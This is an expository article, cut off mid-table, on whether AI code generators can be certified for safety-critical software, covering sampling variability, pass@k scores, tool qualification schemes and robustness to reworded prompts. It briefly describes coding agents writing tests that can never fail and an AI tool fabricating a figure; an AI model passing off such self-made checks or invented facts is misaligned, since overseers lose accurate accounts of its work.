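# Certifying the robustness of AI code generators for safety-critical software

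## Code-generating models and how critical software is approved

A code-generating model is a large language model used to write or change code. Engineers have begun to try these models on safety-critical software, whose failure can kill or injure people. Examples include the programs in medical devices, cars, aircraft and power plants. Banking software is called "critical" rather than safety-critical because the harm from its failure is economic.

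Safety-critical industries had procedures for approving software long before language models existed. These procedures assume that either people or a predictable tool wrote the code. A language model can return a correct program for a request, then a faulty one when the same request is repeated or one word is changed. Some researchers therefore propose certifying the models for robustness, the degree to which a model keeps producing correct code when its input changes in ways that should not matter. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a defined item meets stated requirements.

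An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein. An engineer might ask a model, in plain English, for a function that caps the dose the pump may deliver in an hour at 10 mg. "In an hour" could fairly be read in two ways, and only one is safe. Under the safe reading, the program adds up everything the pump delivered in the past 60 minutes and blocks any dose that would take the total over 10 mg. Under the other, the program resets its count at the start of each clock hour. This second program is tidy and would pass many tests, but it allows 10 mg at 13:55 and another 10 mg at 14:05, which gives the patient double the cap in ten minutes.

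### From a request to a program

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. At each step, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the step. Hydari and Iqbal give an example with four candidate tokens that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1 the top candidate has a probability of 0.637, so a different token is drawn more than a third of the time. The top candidate's probability rises to 0.869 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at T = 2.

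One different draw can change a program. If the model is halfway through the pump function and draws a variable name like "current_hour" instead of "last_60_minutes", every later token builds on that name, and the model will probably write the clock-hour program. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) documented significant differences in correctness, test outputs and structure among programs that ChatGPT produced from identical instructions.

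Outputs still vary in practice when the temperature is set to zero, which makes the software always take the top-scoring token. Computers round the numbers they add, the rounding depends on the order of the additions, and a hosted service may change that order when it batches a request with other customers' requests. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference in the scores changes which one the software picks. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also traces differing zero-temperature outputs to numerical precision.

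In principle, a model can still produce the same program again if the weights, input, random seed and numerical environment are the same. A pump manufacturer can get close to those conditions if it runs the model on its own machines, but not if it uses a hosted model, because the provider controls most of them. A model's configuration is everything that fixes its behaviour (weights, instructions, sampling settings, tools and serving software).

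So far the model has been a completion tool that takes a request, returns code and stops. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model inside a harness, a surrounding program that selects the model's input, gives it tools and determines whether it takes another step. Given the pump request, an agent might open the pump's existing source files, write the function, compile it, run some tests, read the error messages and try again. Each result becomes part of the model's next input, so a stray token can now send the agent to a different file or end the work early.

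In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much results vary when the same test is repeated. They ran each of twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times on the same 500 software problems, for 60,000 attempts in all. The share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst runs of a single combination. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce this difference.

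Comparisons based on only a few runs can therefore badly mislead an evaluator. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six agent-model pairings 52 times each on one machine-learning task. Results typically varied more among identical runs than between the six averages, and comparing two pairings on three runs each put the weaker one ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. Some newer models look steadier. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of agents on web applications, the overall grade of Anthropic's Fable 5 had a standard deviation of 0.004 across three runs, compared with about 0.025 for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, though three runs give only a rough estimate.

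In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models each write three independent C++ programs for each of 851 tasks. The share of programs with a confirmed runtime violation, such as reading past the end of a block of memory, changed by no more than 1.8 percentage points from one round to the next. That stability is good evidence about the models, but the pump will run only one program, and a stable failure rate does not show whether that program is among the failures.

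### Counting correct programs

To score a model at all, an evaluator needs an oracle: whatever decides whether a generated program is correct, be it a set of tests, a reference program or a formal specification. The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes the tests for a task. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the formula that evaluators still use. Generate n programs for a task, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that pass. Then

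pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all tasks, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. The fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random from the n are all faulty.

Suppose a model writes the pump function ten times and six versions pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. For k = 3 there are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to pick three programs and C(4, 3) = 4 ways to pick three faulty ones, so pass@3 is 1 − 4/120, or about 0.97. (The tempting shortcut 1 − 0.4³ gives 0.94; Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.)

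A score of 0.97 should not be reassuring, because it assumes that a developer can generate three programs and recognise the correct one, which requires an oracle that can tell them apart. Chen and colleagues showed how much selection matters with Codex-S, an early OpenAI code model. It solved 77.5% of the problems when they used the tests themselves to choose among 100 programs, but only 44.5% when they used the model's own probabilities.

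For critical software, pass^k is often more relevant than pass@k. It is the probability that all k programs pass, and Bjarnason and colleagues report both measures. It equals C(c, k) / C(n, k), which for the pump with k = 3 is 20/120, or about 0.17. The gap between pass@k and pass^k is also large in real measurements. One agent in their study, built on the open-weight model DeepSWE-preview, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%.

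Each of these scores also counts a faulty program as correct if its oracle misses the fault. For example, the clock-hour program passes if no test gives the pump one dose just before the hour and another just after it.

### How safety-critical software wins approval

Hardware wears out, and engineers can estimate how often a part will fail. The clock-hour program, by contrast, does the same wrong thing every time a nurse requests a second dose at 14:05, and only a design change will fix it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, calls this a systematic failure. Engineers can't look up a systematic failure rate as they can for a hardware part, so approval of software rests largely on evidence about how the developers specified, built and checked it.

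Under IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, developers first identify the situations that could endanger people, assess the risk of each, and use extra methods against systematic errors for the most dangerous ones (*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, 2024). They then write requirements based on this analysis. For the pump, one requirement would be that the total dose in any period of 60 minutes shall not exceed the programmed limit. This rules out the clock-hour program, which the engineer's plain-English request allowed.

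Developers must then show traceability. A reviewer must be able to follow links from each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it, and from each piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it. Code with no requirement behind it is suspect. Verification means checking the software by review, testing and analysis. For the most dangerous software, someone other than the code's author must do much of this checking.

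Verification includes checking that code complies with a coding standard, a list of constructs that programmers must avoid because they are ambiguous or error-prone. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked five free chatbots for checksum code "100% compliant" with one such standard, MISRA C++. Each chatbot's code had between 13 and 67 violations. These counts have little value today because each model received only one prompt and stronger models have since replaced all five. The test still shows why code must be checked for compliance even when the prompt asks for it.

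The amount of evidence developers must provide depends on the software's integrity level, a grade based on the harm a failure could cause. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SIL), which depend on the severity of the damage and the probability that it occurs, according to *AI at work* (2021). Cars have automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), and aircraft have development assurance levels (DAL). Both use letters but rank them in opposite directions, which often causes confusion.

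| Field | Standard | Grades, from least to most strict |
|---|---|---|
| General industry | IEC 61508 | SIL 1 to SIL 4 |
| Road vehicles | ISO 26262 | ASIL A to ASIL D |
| Civil aircraft | DO-178C | Level E to Level A |
| Medical devices | IEC 62304 | Class A to Class C |

A dose cap whose failure could kill a patient belongs in Class C.

"Standard", "evaluation", "certificate" and "approval" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A standard is a document that lists requirements. An evaluation is a measurement, such as a pass@1 of 0.6, and someone must set a threshold before the result counts as a pass or a fail. ISO's *Conformity assessment* defines a certificate as written assurance from an independent body that an item meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. A regulator's approval is permission to put the product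 into use.

In aviation, for example, two industry organisations, RTCA and EUROCAE, wrote the software standard DO-178C. The European regulator, EASA, accepts it in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) as one way to satisfy the law, "but not the only means". An applicant who follows it must meet every objective for the software's level and submit specified records to EASA, which decides whether to approve the aircraft or the equipment. An applicant may use another method if it ensures equivalent safety and EASA agrees. In principle, an applicant with AI-written code could therefore argue for a new kind of evidence without waiting for a new edition of the standard.

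### AI in the product and AI as its author

In safety-critical industries, "AI safety" can refer to AI that runs inside a product or to AI that writes the product's code. In the first case, a neural network in a drug pump might read the patient's vital signs and set the dose. In the second, a model writes the pump's code during development and is not used when the pump runs. The pump then contains an ordinary program that engineers can read, test and sometimes prove correct before any patient is connected.

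Most AI safety standards address AI inside the product. A survey by Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, lists ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles and AS6983 for aeronautical products that implement AI, among others. In a typical example, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to an AI system that estimates the charge left in a car's battery. The safeguards in these standards include a conventional back-up that takes over when the AI behaves incorrectly and a supervisor that keeps its outputs within limits. Both safeguards act while the AI is running in the product, so they do not cover a model that finished generating the product's code before the product was switched on.

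The scope of the 2024 technical report includes using AI to write code, as part of the "use of AI systems to design and develop safety related functions". But the report's chapters deal mainly with AI as a working part of a safety system, and ISO/IEC observe that mature safety standards did not yet address AI and that some forbade it. A successor series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in development. BSI, the British standards body, says the series' scope includes AI that helps to "design, develop and verify" safety functions. One part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

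Industry is already using code-generating models. *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari et al., 2025) describes a workflow in which language models extract requirements from documents, restate them in a formal notation that engineers can check, and then generate code, usually for a simulator first. A human expert still reviews the results. A single vehicle can have hundreds of thousands of requirements, which makes automation attractive but also puts pressure on the reviewer.

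The closest process in existing rules is tool qualification, which establishes enough trust in a development tool that engineers need not fully check its output. Whether a code-generating model could ever qualify depends on three questions: whether an authorised body should certify the model or something else in the chain that ends with the pump's program, how anyone can show that a model is robust, and what happens to the certificate when the model changes.

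## Whether to certify the program, the tool, the model or the process

Suppose a model has written the dose-cap function. An authorised body could certify the function itself, the model as a tool in this one project, the model in general, or the manufacturer's software development process.

| Object | What the authorised body would state |
|---|---|
| Program | This dose-cap program meets its requirements, including the limit over any 60 minutes. |
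| Tool | In this project, engineers may rely on this version of the model for this task without repeating a named check. |
| Model | In this configuration, the model still writes correct code at a stated rate when requests change in stated ways. |
| Process | The manufacturer specifies, builds and checks software in a way that meets a standard, whoever or whatever writes the code. |

Only a certificate for the program concerns the code that runs in the pump. Certificates for the tool, the model or the process concern how that code was produced, and a good tool or process can still produce a faulty program. They are attractive because one certificate covers many programs.

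That breadth makes it harder to tell what a certificate covers. Canonical, the company behind the Linux distribution Ubuntu, is working with the certifier TÜV SÜD towards quality and safety certification. It presented the plan in June 2026 at a London workshop co-hosted by ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on Linux in safety-critical systems. Listeners asked how a process certificate could cover the roughly 30,000 packages in one Ubuntu repository. The answer was that it covers whichever supported packages a customer uses. Such a certificate is evidence about how Canonical maintains those packages, but it does not mean anyone has checked each one for faults.

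The same software could be both a qualified tool and a certified model. Tool qualification applies to one task in one project, while a model certificate would hold for every buyer who uses the certified configuration.

### Who proposes what

The proposal to certify models for robustness comes from Liu, Foundjem and colleagues at Polytechnique Montréal. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026), they reworded programming tasks, measured how much models' pass rates fell, and tried to reduce the drop with further training. They argue that regulators must ensure that models used for safety-critical code are robust, and they offer their framework as "a practical basis for developing robustness evaluation standards and certification procedures".

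That claim takes up one short paragraph on policy. It contains no pass mark, no certifying body and no rule for when a certificate lapses, so Liu and colleagues offer only a way to measure robustness. They acknowledge that they tested only smaller models, and warn that results may differ above 8 billion parameters. They changed only the task description, and they did not test whether robustness makes the code more secure. They also evaluated only Python, and preliminary tests on Java and C++ showed a notable drop in performance. This limit matters because the project's industrial partners include Thales Canada, Bell Textron, CAE and Bombardier, and aerospace companies write most of their flight software in languages such as C, C++ and Ada.

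*AI-DAL* (Cox, 2024) adapts aviation's assurance levels to the security of AI systems of every kind. An assessor assumes that the system fails completely and assigns a level based on the worst likely consequence, without estimating how probable the failure is. Inconvenience to users gives level D, and economic, social or emotional harm gives level C, or level B if the harm is significant. Any physical harm to people gives level A. The rule for physical harm is stricter than aviation's, under which a failure that may cause minor injuries is Level C. The developer would then submit a Plan for AI Software Aspects of Certification and traceable records of compliance. Cox leaves open what each level should require.

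Cox does not discuss code generators, but under Cox's scheme the same model would need level A to write pump software and level D at most to write a canteen menu page. The level therefore has to attach to a use of the model, which fits Cox's preference for regulating by use case. Cox has no measurement to go with the levels. Liu and colleagues have a measurement, but neither source provides the thresholds needed to connect it to levels.

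Others would leave the model uncertified. Leif Driebold of the test-tool company BTC Embedded Systems, who spoke at the Safety Critical Systems Club's London seminar *AI in a Safety Workflow* in October 2026, holds that AI output can be trusted only after independent, deterministic verification. Assurance would then rest mainly on checking the program. At the same seminar, Ben Fulford of the consultancy BMT argued for relying mainly on the process, by engineering the workflow around the model: what information it receives, what constrains it, and what checks its output before a person does.

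### How tool qualification works

Engineers rarely read the machine code that a compiler produces, so they need another reason to trust it. In aviation, tool qualification must provide at least as much confidence as the work the tool replaces.

The first step is to decide whether a tool needs qualification. *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook* (Kornecki, 2007) lists the three questions that the US aviation regulator, the FAA, used under DO-178B, the predecessor of today's standard. Could the tool insert an error into the software or fail to detect one? Will its output go unverified? Does it eliminate, reduce or automate a process that the standard requires? A tool needs qualification only if all three answers are yes.

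The next step is to grade the tool. Under DO-178C, the engineer picks one of three criteria:

- Criterion 1 applies if the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software and the tool could insert an error.
- Criterion 2 applies if the tool could miss an error and engineers also use its results to justify dropping or reducing some other process.
- Criterion 3 applies if the tool could miss an error but replaces only the check it was built to perform.

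The criterion and the software's level together give a tool qualification level (TQL), as Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, sets out:

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The companion document DO-330 lists the evidence needed for each level. TQL-1 is the strictest, and at the strict end tools are tested almost as rigorously as Level A software.

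Car makers follow part 8 of ISO 26262, which grades a tool on its impact and on error detection. Tool impact is TI1 if the tool cannot introduce or miss an error in safety-related work, and TI2 if it can. Tool error detection ranges from TD1, high confidence that the tool's errors will be prevented or caught, to TD3, low confidence. According to the chipmaker Renesas, the two grades determine the tool confidence level (TCL), which determines the acceptable qualification methods. A TI1 tool is always TCL1, while a TI2 tool has the same TCL number as its TD number. Tools at TCL1 need no qualification. For the higher levels, engineers can test the tool, assess how its maker developed it, or point to a long record of successful use.

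IEC 61508 sorts tools by what they produce. According to UL (2024), a certification company, a T1 tool, such as a text editor, generates nothing that can contribute to the executable code. A T2 tool supports testing or verification, so it can miss a fault but cannot create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that can end up in the executable code. Developers need evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification. If they can't get it, they must have effective measures to control failures caused by the tool's faults.

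All three schemes let engineers avoid qualifying a tool if they verify its output. In aviation, a tool whose output is verified needs no qualification. In cars, thorough checking puts the tool in TD1 and therefore TCL1. Under IEC 61508 the tool stays in class T3, but checks on its output can replace evidence about the tool. Kornecki observed that engineers therefore had little incentive to qualify development tools, because verifying the output took much less effort. Engineers had used many unqualified tools to build certified aircraft.

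### Where a language model lands

| | Model writes code, nobody checks it | Model writes code, engineers fully verify it | Model reviews code in place of a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-330 | TQL-1 to TQL-4, by software level | No qualification | TQL-4 or TQL-5 |
| ISO 26262-8 | TCL3 | TCL1 | TCL1 to TCL3, depending on later checks |
| IEC 61508 | T3, with evidence about the tool | T3, with checks on its output instead | T2 |

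A coding agent often writes a function and its tests together, and those tests should not count as full verification. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) gives an example in which a test of a temperature conversion gets its expected answer by calling the function under test, so the test can never fail. An agent that misread "in an hour" could likewise write the clock-hour program and tests that it passes.

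Engineers who want to skip verification would have to qualify the model, and much of the evidence needed for that does not exist. Qualification begins with a description of what the tool should do, including how it should respond in abnormal conditions. A compiler's maker can write this description because the language definition fixes what each statement means, but some English requests have two fair readings, so nobody can specify the correct response to every request. A manufacturer could accept only requests in a strict template, but the model would then do the job of a conventional code generator, which is easier to qualify.

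Practitioners more often point to determinism. DO-178B defined a deterministic tool as one that produces the same output for the same input in the same environment. Charrier (2026), in *AI-Based Tooling*, objects that AI results are probabilistic and do not fit the predictability that qualification depends on. This is a real obstacle for hosted models, but a model on the manufacturer's own machines can come close to meeting the definition, which, as Kornecki notes, does not cover how a tool generates its output. The same model could still write the correct program for one wording of a request and the clock-hour program for another, every time. Testing one request would then reveal little about similar requests. Lack of robustness may therefore be a deeper obstacle than nondeterminism, because robustness is the property that would make test evidence informative.

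A model also lacks the development records that reviewers expect for the strictest levels, which trace a tool's requirements through its design to its code. Its behaviour comes from weights adjusted in training, and no engineer wrote a requirement for any particular weight. The provider owns much of what could be documented, such as the training data. Kornecki wrote in 2007 that efforts to qualify a bought-in tool were "most likely doomed" unless its maker disclosed the design, and that applies even more to a commercial language model. Seres, whose company sells AI software for aerospace documentation, concluded that DO-330 qualification was "currently not feasible for LLMs".

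### The case for certifying the model

If models cannot pass tool qualification, a robustness certificate might supply a different kind of evidence. The argument for one has four premises:

1. People will rely on generated code that they have not fully checked.
2. Errors in that code can do serious harm.
3. Models make more errors when their input changes in realistic ways.
4. An evaluator can measure this beforehand, and the result carries over to actual use.

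Part of the case for incomplete checking is that there can be too much material to check in full. In *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) report that NVIDIA's vehicle software depends on thousands of documents that must agree with one another. Comparing the tens of millions of pairs by hand would take tens of thousands of engineering days. Fulford describes how the problem grows as AI improves. An early language model got about 80% of a hazard study right, and an engineer could check every line. A later tool produced thousands of accurate lines in minutes, and Fulford thinks that asking people to review them all turns oversight into "theatre". Neither example is about code, but generated code can also become too much for people to check.

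If automated checks covered every requirement, nobody would be relying on unchecked code, and this premise would be false. Driebold thinks such checks are getting closer because AI can now prepare the formal requirements and test cases that used to make rigorous verification slow. The premise also conflicts with the rules, which already forbid aircraft developers from relying on unverified code from an unqualified model. Supporters of a model certificate need to decide whether it should permit such reliance or limit the damage when engineers check badly, because permitting it would take far stronger evidence.

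Serious harm is the easiest premise to accept for the pump, because a wrong dose can kill. The premise is false for software whose failure doesn't affect safety, and it is weaker where an independent safeguard, such as a mechanical flow limiter, caps the dose whatever the program does. A rule requiring every code-generating model to be certified would therefore be too broad.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the premise about input changes by replacing "return the sorted list" with "give back the list in order", which they say can make some models omit required checks. Evidence that current models keep their pass rates under the rewordings engineers actually use would refute the premise. So would a working practice that removes the variation, such as deriving every request from a formal requirement in a fixed format. A model whose pass rate drops only slightly under rewording is not necessarily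 safe, since it might solve only 40% of tasks under any wording.

The last premise is the weakest, because robustness scores on test tasks may not predict error rates in a manufacturer's own work. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks do not represent industrial code, which has many modules and specialised interfaces. To find out, someone would have to test a model on requests from real safety-critical projects and compare its scores with the number of faults in later projects.

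Even if a model's certified score carried over perfectly to a new project, it would not identify which functions were faulty. Suppose a certificate guaranteed that 99% of a model's functions were correct under any reasonable wording of the prompt. A project with 1,000 generated functions would have about ten faulty ones, and engineers would have to check all 1,000 to find them. If those checks were imperfect, the certificate could still help a manufacturer choose a model. With checks that catch 95% of faulty functions, a model that is wrong 10% of the time would leave an average of five faulty functions in the product. A model that is wrong 1% of the time would leave an average of 0.5, and about 39% of such products would contain at least one. These figures assume that faults are independent and that the checks catch the same share of faults for both models. The second assumption may be optimistic,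 because the better model's remaining faults are probably subtler.

### Human programmers and shared errors

No safety standard requires programmers to show that they would write the same correct function however someone worded the request. Programmers also misread requirements, and one could easily have written the clock-hour program. Standards require competent staff, but approval depends on the work they produce. It is unclear why a model should have to pass a test that programmers don't.

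Some verification research already treats the code's authorship as irrelevant. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) calls its checking tools "agnostic to the origin of the code". The paper first applies them to code written by human engineers, then reports preliminary experiments on modules written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o. The models often matched the intended interface even without its formal contract, a precise statement of how the module must behave towards the rest of the software. The tools still needed that contract to prove that the behaviour was correct. The experiments are few, but they show that engineers can apply the same checks to human-written and AI-generated code.

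The objection is strongest against a certificate that would replace checks on the code. DO-178C requires verification however skilled the programmer is, so such a certificate would give a model's code an exemption that no human's code receives. The objection is weaker if the certificate adds to the checks, because reviewers learned their habits on human mistakes and a model can produce far more code than they can read, often in a style that looks finished. These are reasons to worry about the model as well as its code, although better checks would address them too.

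A better reply is that one model writes code for many firms. Suppose ten manufacturers each have a 5% chance of shipping a pump design with the clock-hour fault. If their errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one design has the fault, but only about a 1% chance that three or more do. If all ten use the same model and its error is fully shared, there is a 5% chance that every design has the fault and a 95% chance that none does. The expected number of faulty designs is 0.5 in both cases, but when the error is shared, a hospital that discovers the fault can't avoid it by switching to another of the ten brands. A common safeguard in aircraft is to have separate teams write two versions of a function, so that both are unlikely to fail together. Some of that protection may be lost if both teams use the same model.

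Real errors would lie between these extremes. Firms word their requests differently, and random sampling varies the output, so two firms may get different programs from one model. Human programmers also share textbooks and misconceptions. An evaluator could measure how much errors overlap by giving several firms' requests for the same function to one model and to separate human teams, then counting how often the same fault appears.

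Shared errors are a reason to evaluate a widely used model centrally, but the evaluation need not lead to a certificate. Compilers are also used by many firms. DO-330 divides the work of qualifying a tool between its developer and its user, and Rapita Systems describes the "qualification kits" in which vendors supply their share of the evidence. Each user still has to cover its own use of the tool. A model provider could supply robustness results in the same way, along with a public list of known faults. Kornecki notes that aviation authorities approve software only as part of a particular aircraft or engine, so a kit would fit existing practice better than a general certificate for the model.

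### How practitioners classify AI tools now

The June 2026 workshop gives a narrow view of current practice. ELISA (2026) limited in-person attendance to 35, and the participants were already interested in Linux and safety. Charrier, who works at the embedded-software company Wind River, proposed keeping a human in the loop until the qualification standards change. In the discussion, this became a working assumption that developers can use AI but cannot claim credit for its output, meaning they cannot present it as proof that they have met a requirement of the standard.

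Seres recommends a similar approach for avionics and spacecraft. The model remains an unqualified tool, and the developer traces every AI-generated requirement, test and piece of code, recording whether someone has reviewed each one. Without those records, nobody can later tell which parts of a project still need a person's attention.

NVIDIA has worked out an ISO 26262 classification for a tool that reviews the written requirements for the company's vehicle operating system. The tool flags problems but cannot edit anything. Di Miscio and Saracino split it into eight processing phases, of which five are deterministic, two are mixed and one consists mainly of language-model analysis. They grade the tool TI2 because it could influence safety-related requirements, and TD1 because of safeguards in the tool, rules for its use and later checks. The expected result is TCL1. The tool must not be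 the only evidence that the requirements are adequate. Its designers accept extra false alarms to miss fewer defects.

TCL1 depends on engineers continuing to check requirements carefully. Di Miscio and Saracino warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and of missed defects that lead to complacency. If engineers start to skim requirements that the tool has passed, confidence in catching its errors falls and TD1 is no longer justified. NVIDIA could test this by planting defects in requirements and measuring how many the engineers find with and without the tool. For now the company is giving priority to tools that review work, and would allow tools that generate safety-related work only once the review tools have proved reliable. Another reason for caution is that an AI search tool fabricated a cost figure in another NVIDIA speaker's presentation at the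 workshop.

Practice differs partly because the standards leave a gap. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), states in its scope that it gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. The ISO/IEC technical report of the same year contains no requirements, though exida (2025), a safety consultancy, expects its content to become requirements in the next version of IEC 61508. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* points to an appendix in the draft ISO 22440 on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Work on that draft was still in progress in October 2026, when Hugues Bonnin of the car supplier AUMOVIO, who works on it, described its strengths and blind spots at the Safety Critical Systems Club seminar.

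## Robustness to differently worded requests

Two engineers who need the same dose-cap function will ask for it in different words. One may mistype something, and the other may paste in code with unusual formatting. Such differences are called input variability, and a robust model gives both engineers a correct program. To test for this, evaluators edit a request whose correct answer they know and check whether the model's program is still correct. The edit must be meaning-preserving, which means that it leaves the required program behaviour the same, so that the known answer still applies.

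The engineer's original request is a poor starting point for such a test because "in an hour" is ambiguous. A better one is "Write a function that blocks any dose that would take the total delivered in the past 60 minutes above 10 mg."

### Kinds of change

*Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2025) sorts edits by what they alter (the task description, the code or its comments) and by size (characters, words or sentences). The table applies these categories to the pump request, with a separate row for formatting.

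| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Characters: typos, swapped letters, odd capitals | "…the total delviered in the past 60 minutes…" |
| Words: synonyms, altered word endings | "…a function that refuses any dose…" |
| Sentences: reordering, translation into another language and back | "If a dose would take the total for the past 60 minutes above 10 mg, the function must block it." |
| Formatting: line breaks, tabs, bullet points | The same request with a line break after "function" |
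| Surrounding code: renamed variables, rewritten loops | The existing pump code calls its list of past doses "history" instead of "dose_log" |

All of these can happen by accident. An attacker could also choose edits on purpose, which is a harder test than the random edits in the experiments below.

### Measuring robustness

The simplest measure is relative degradation, the share of a model's original pass rate that is lost when its inputs change:

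relative degradation = (pass@k on original requests − pass@k on changed requests) / pass@k on original requests

A model that solves 60% of tasks as originally worded and 45% after rewording has a relative degradation of 25%. The degradation is negative if the model does better on the reworded requests.

An average can hide a lot of failures if each rewording breaks a different task. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, an early benchmark for this problem, therefore measured the worst case. ReCode creates s changed versions of each request, and the model gets credit only if it solves all of them. Suppose the model makes n attempts at every version, and let r be the number of attempts on which it solved all s versions. Then

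Robust Pass_s@k = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all tasks. This is the pass@k formula with a stricter count of successes. Robust Drop is the relative degradation with Robust Pass as the score on changed requests.

The next table shows how much the two measures can differ. A model attempts each of ten tasks once in the original wording and once in each of five rewordings, A to E.

| Task | Original | A | B | C | D | E | Solves all five rewordings |
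|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dose cap) | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | no |
| 2 | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass | no |
| 3 | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | no |
| 4 | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass | no |
| 5 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | no |
| 6 to 9 (each) | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | yes |
| 10 | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | no |
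| Tasks solved | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 4 |

The model solves an average of 8.8 tasks per rewording, compared with 9 originally, so its relative degradation is about 2%. Its Robust Pass is only 0.4, a Robust Drop of 56%. Five of the nine tasks it first solved, including the dose cap, fail under at least one rewording, so a manufacturer that saw only the 2% would wrongly conclude that wording hardly matters. ReCode's Robust Relative measure counts changes in both directions. It is 0.6 here because, besides those five tasks, one task goes from fail to pass under some rewording.

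A Robust Pass score means little without the value of s, because adding more versions can lower the score but never raise it. Wang and colleagues recommend s = 5 to keep the test demanding without requiring too much computation. Random sampling also lowers the score. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each attempt will pass all five only 59% of the time, even if the requests are identical. Wang and colleagues limited this problem in their main tests by always taking the top-scoring token. A hosted model's output can vary even then, so an evaluator should also run the original request s times and attribute only the additional drop in score to the wording.

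Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, ask how much a request can change before the model fails. They need a distance between two texts, which could be the number of edited words or a distance between numerical representations of the sentences. If t is the original request and S is the set of allowed rewordings, then

minimal distance to failure = the smallest distance(x, t) among all x in S on which the model fails

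A rewording is "safe" if the model succeeds on it and on every rewording closer to t. This gives the second measure:

maximal safe distance = the largest distance(x, t) among all safe x in S

For example, a model might succeed on versions of the pump request at distances 0.2 and 0.4, fail at 0.5, and succeed again at 0.7. Its minimal distance to failure is 0.5 and its maximal safe distance is 0.4. The success at 0.7 doesn't raise the maximal safe distance because the model failed on a closer version. The two distances can differ because requests change by whole words or characters. They coincide for images, where a pixel can change by a tiny amount. Paul and colleagues prove that the maximal safe distance never exceeds the minimal distance to failure. In practice both are estimates, because an evaluator can try only some of the possible rewordings.

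### Experiments with small and older models

ReCode contains more than 30 kinds of change. Wang and colleagues applied them to HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks that many later studies also use. The strongest model they tested, CodeGen-16B, solved 30.5% of HumanEval tasks in their original wording. It solved only 12.8% under every edit to the task description, with up to 50 versions of each task. Edits to half-written code lowered scores the most. On MBPP, the model's score fell from 57.1% to 3.8% under changes such as renaming variables and rewriting loops. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since far stronger models have replaced the 2022 models.

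In the more recent experiment behind the proposal to certify models, Liu and colleagues started with six base models. Two were the same model, CodeLlama-7B, loaded at different numerical precisions, and the others were StarCoderBase-1B, StarCoderBase-3B, CodeGen-2B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. They fine-tuned (further trained) each one separately on 33 datasets, which produced 198 new models. One dataset contained 30,087 ordinary programming requests with their answers. The other 32 contained edited requests and differed in the kind of edit, the share of requests edited or the amount of data.

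There were nine kinds of edit:

- Characters: random typos, swapped letters and changed capitals.
- Words: added synonyms, substituted synonyms and altered word endings.
- Sentences: translation into another language and back, a switch to the past tense and a switch to the future tense.

Liu and colleagues then tested the models on 161 HumanEval tasks and 427 MBPP tasks, with both original and edited descriptions. These are the average pass@1 scores for HumanEval:

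| Models | Original requests | Edited requests | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
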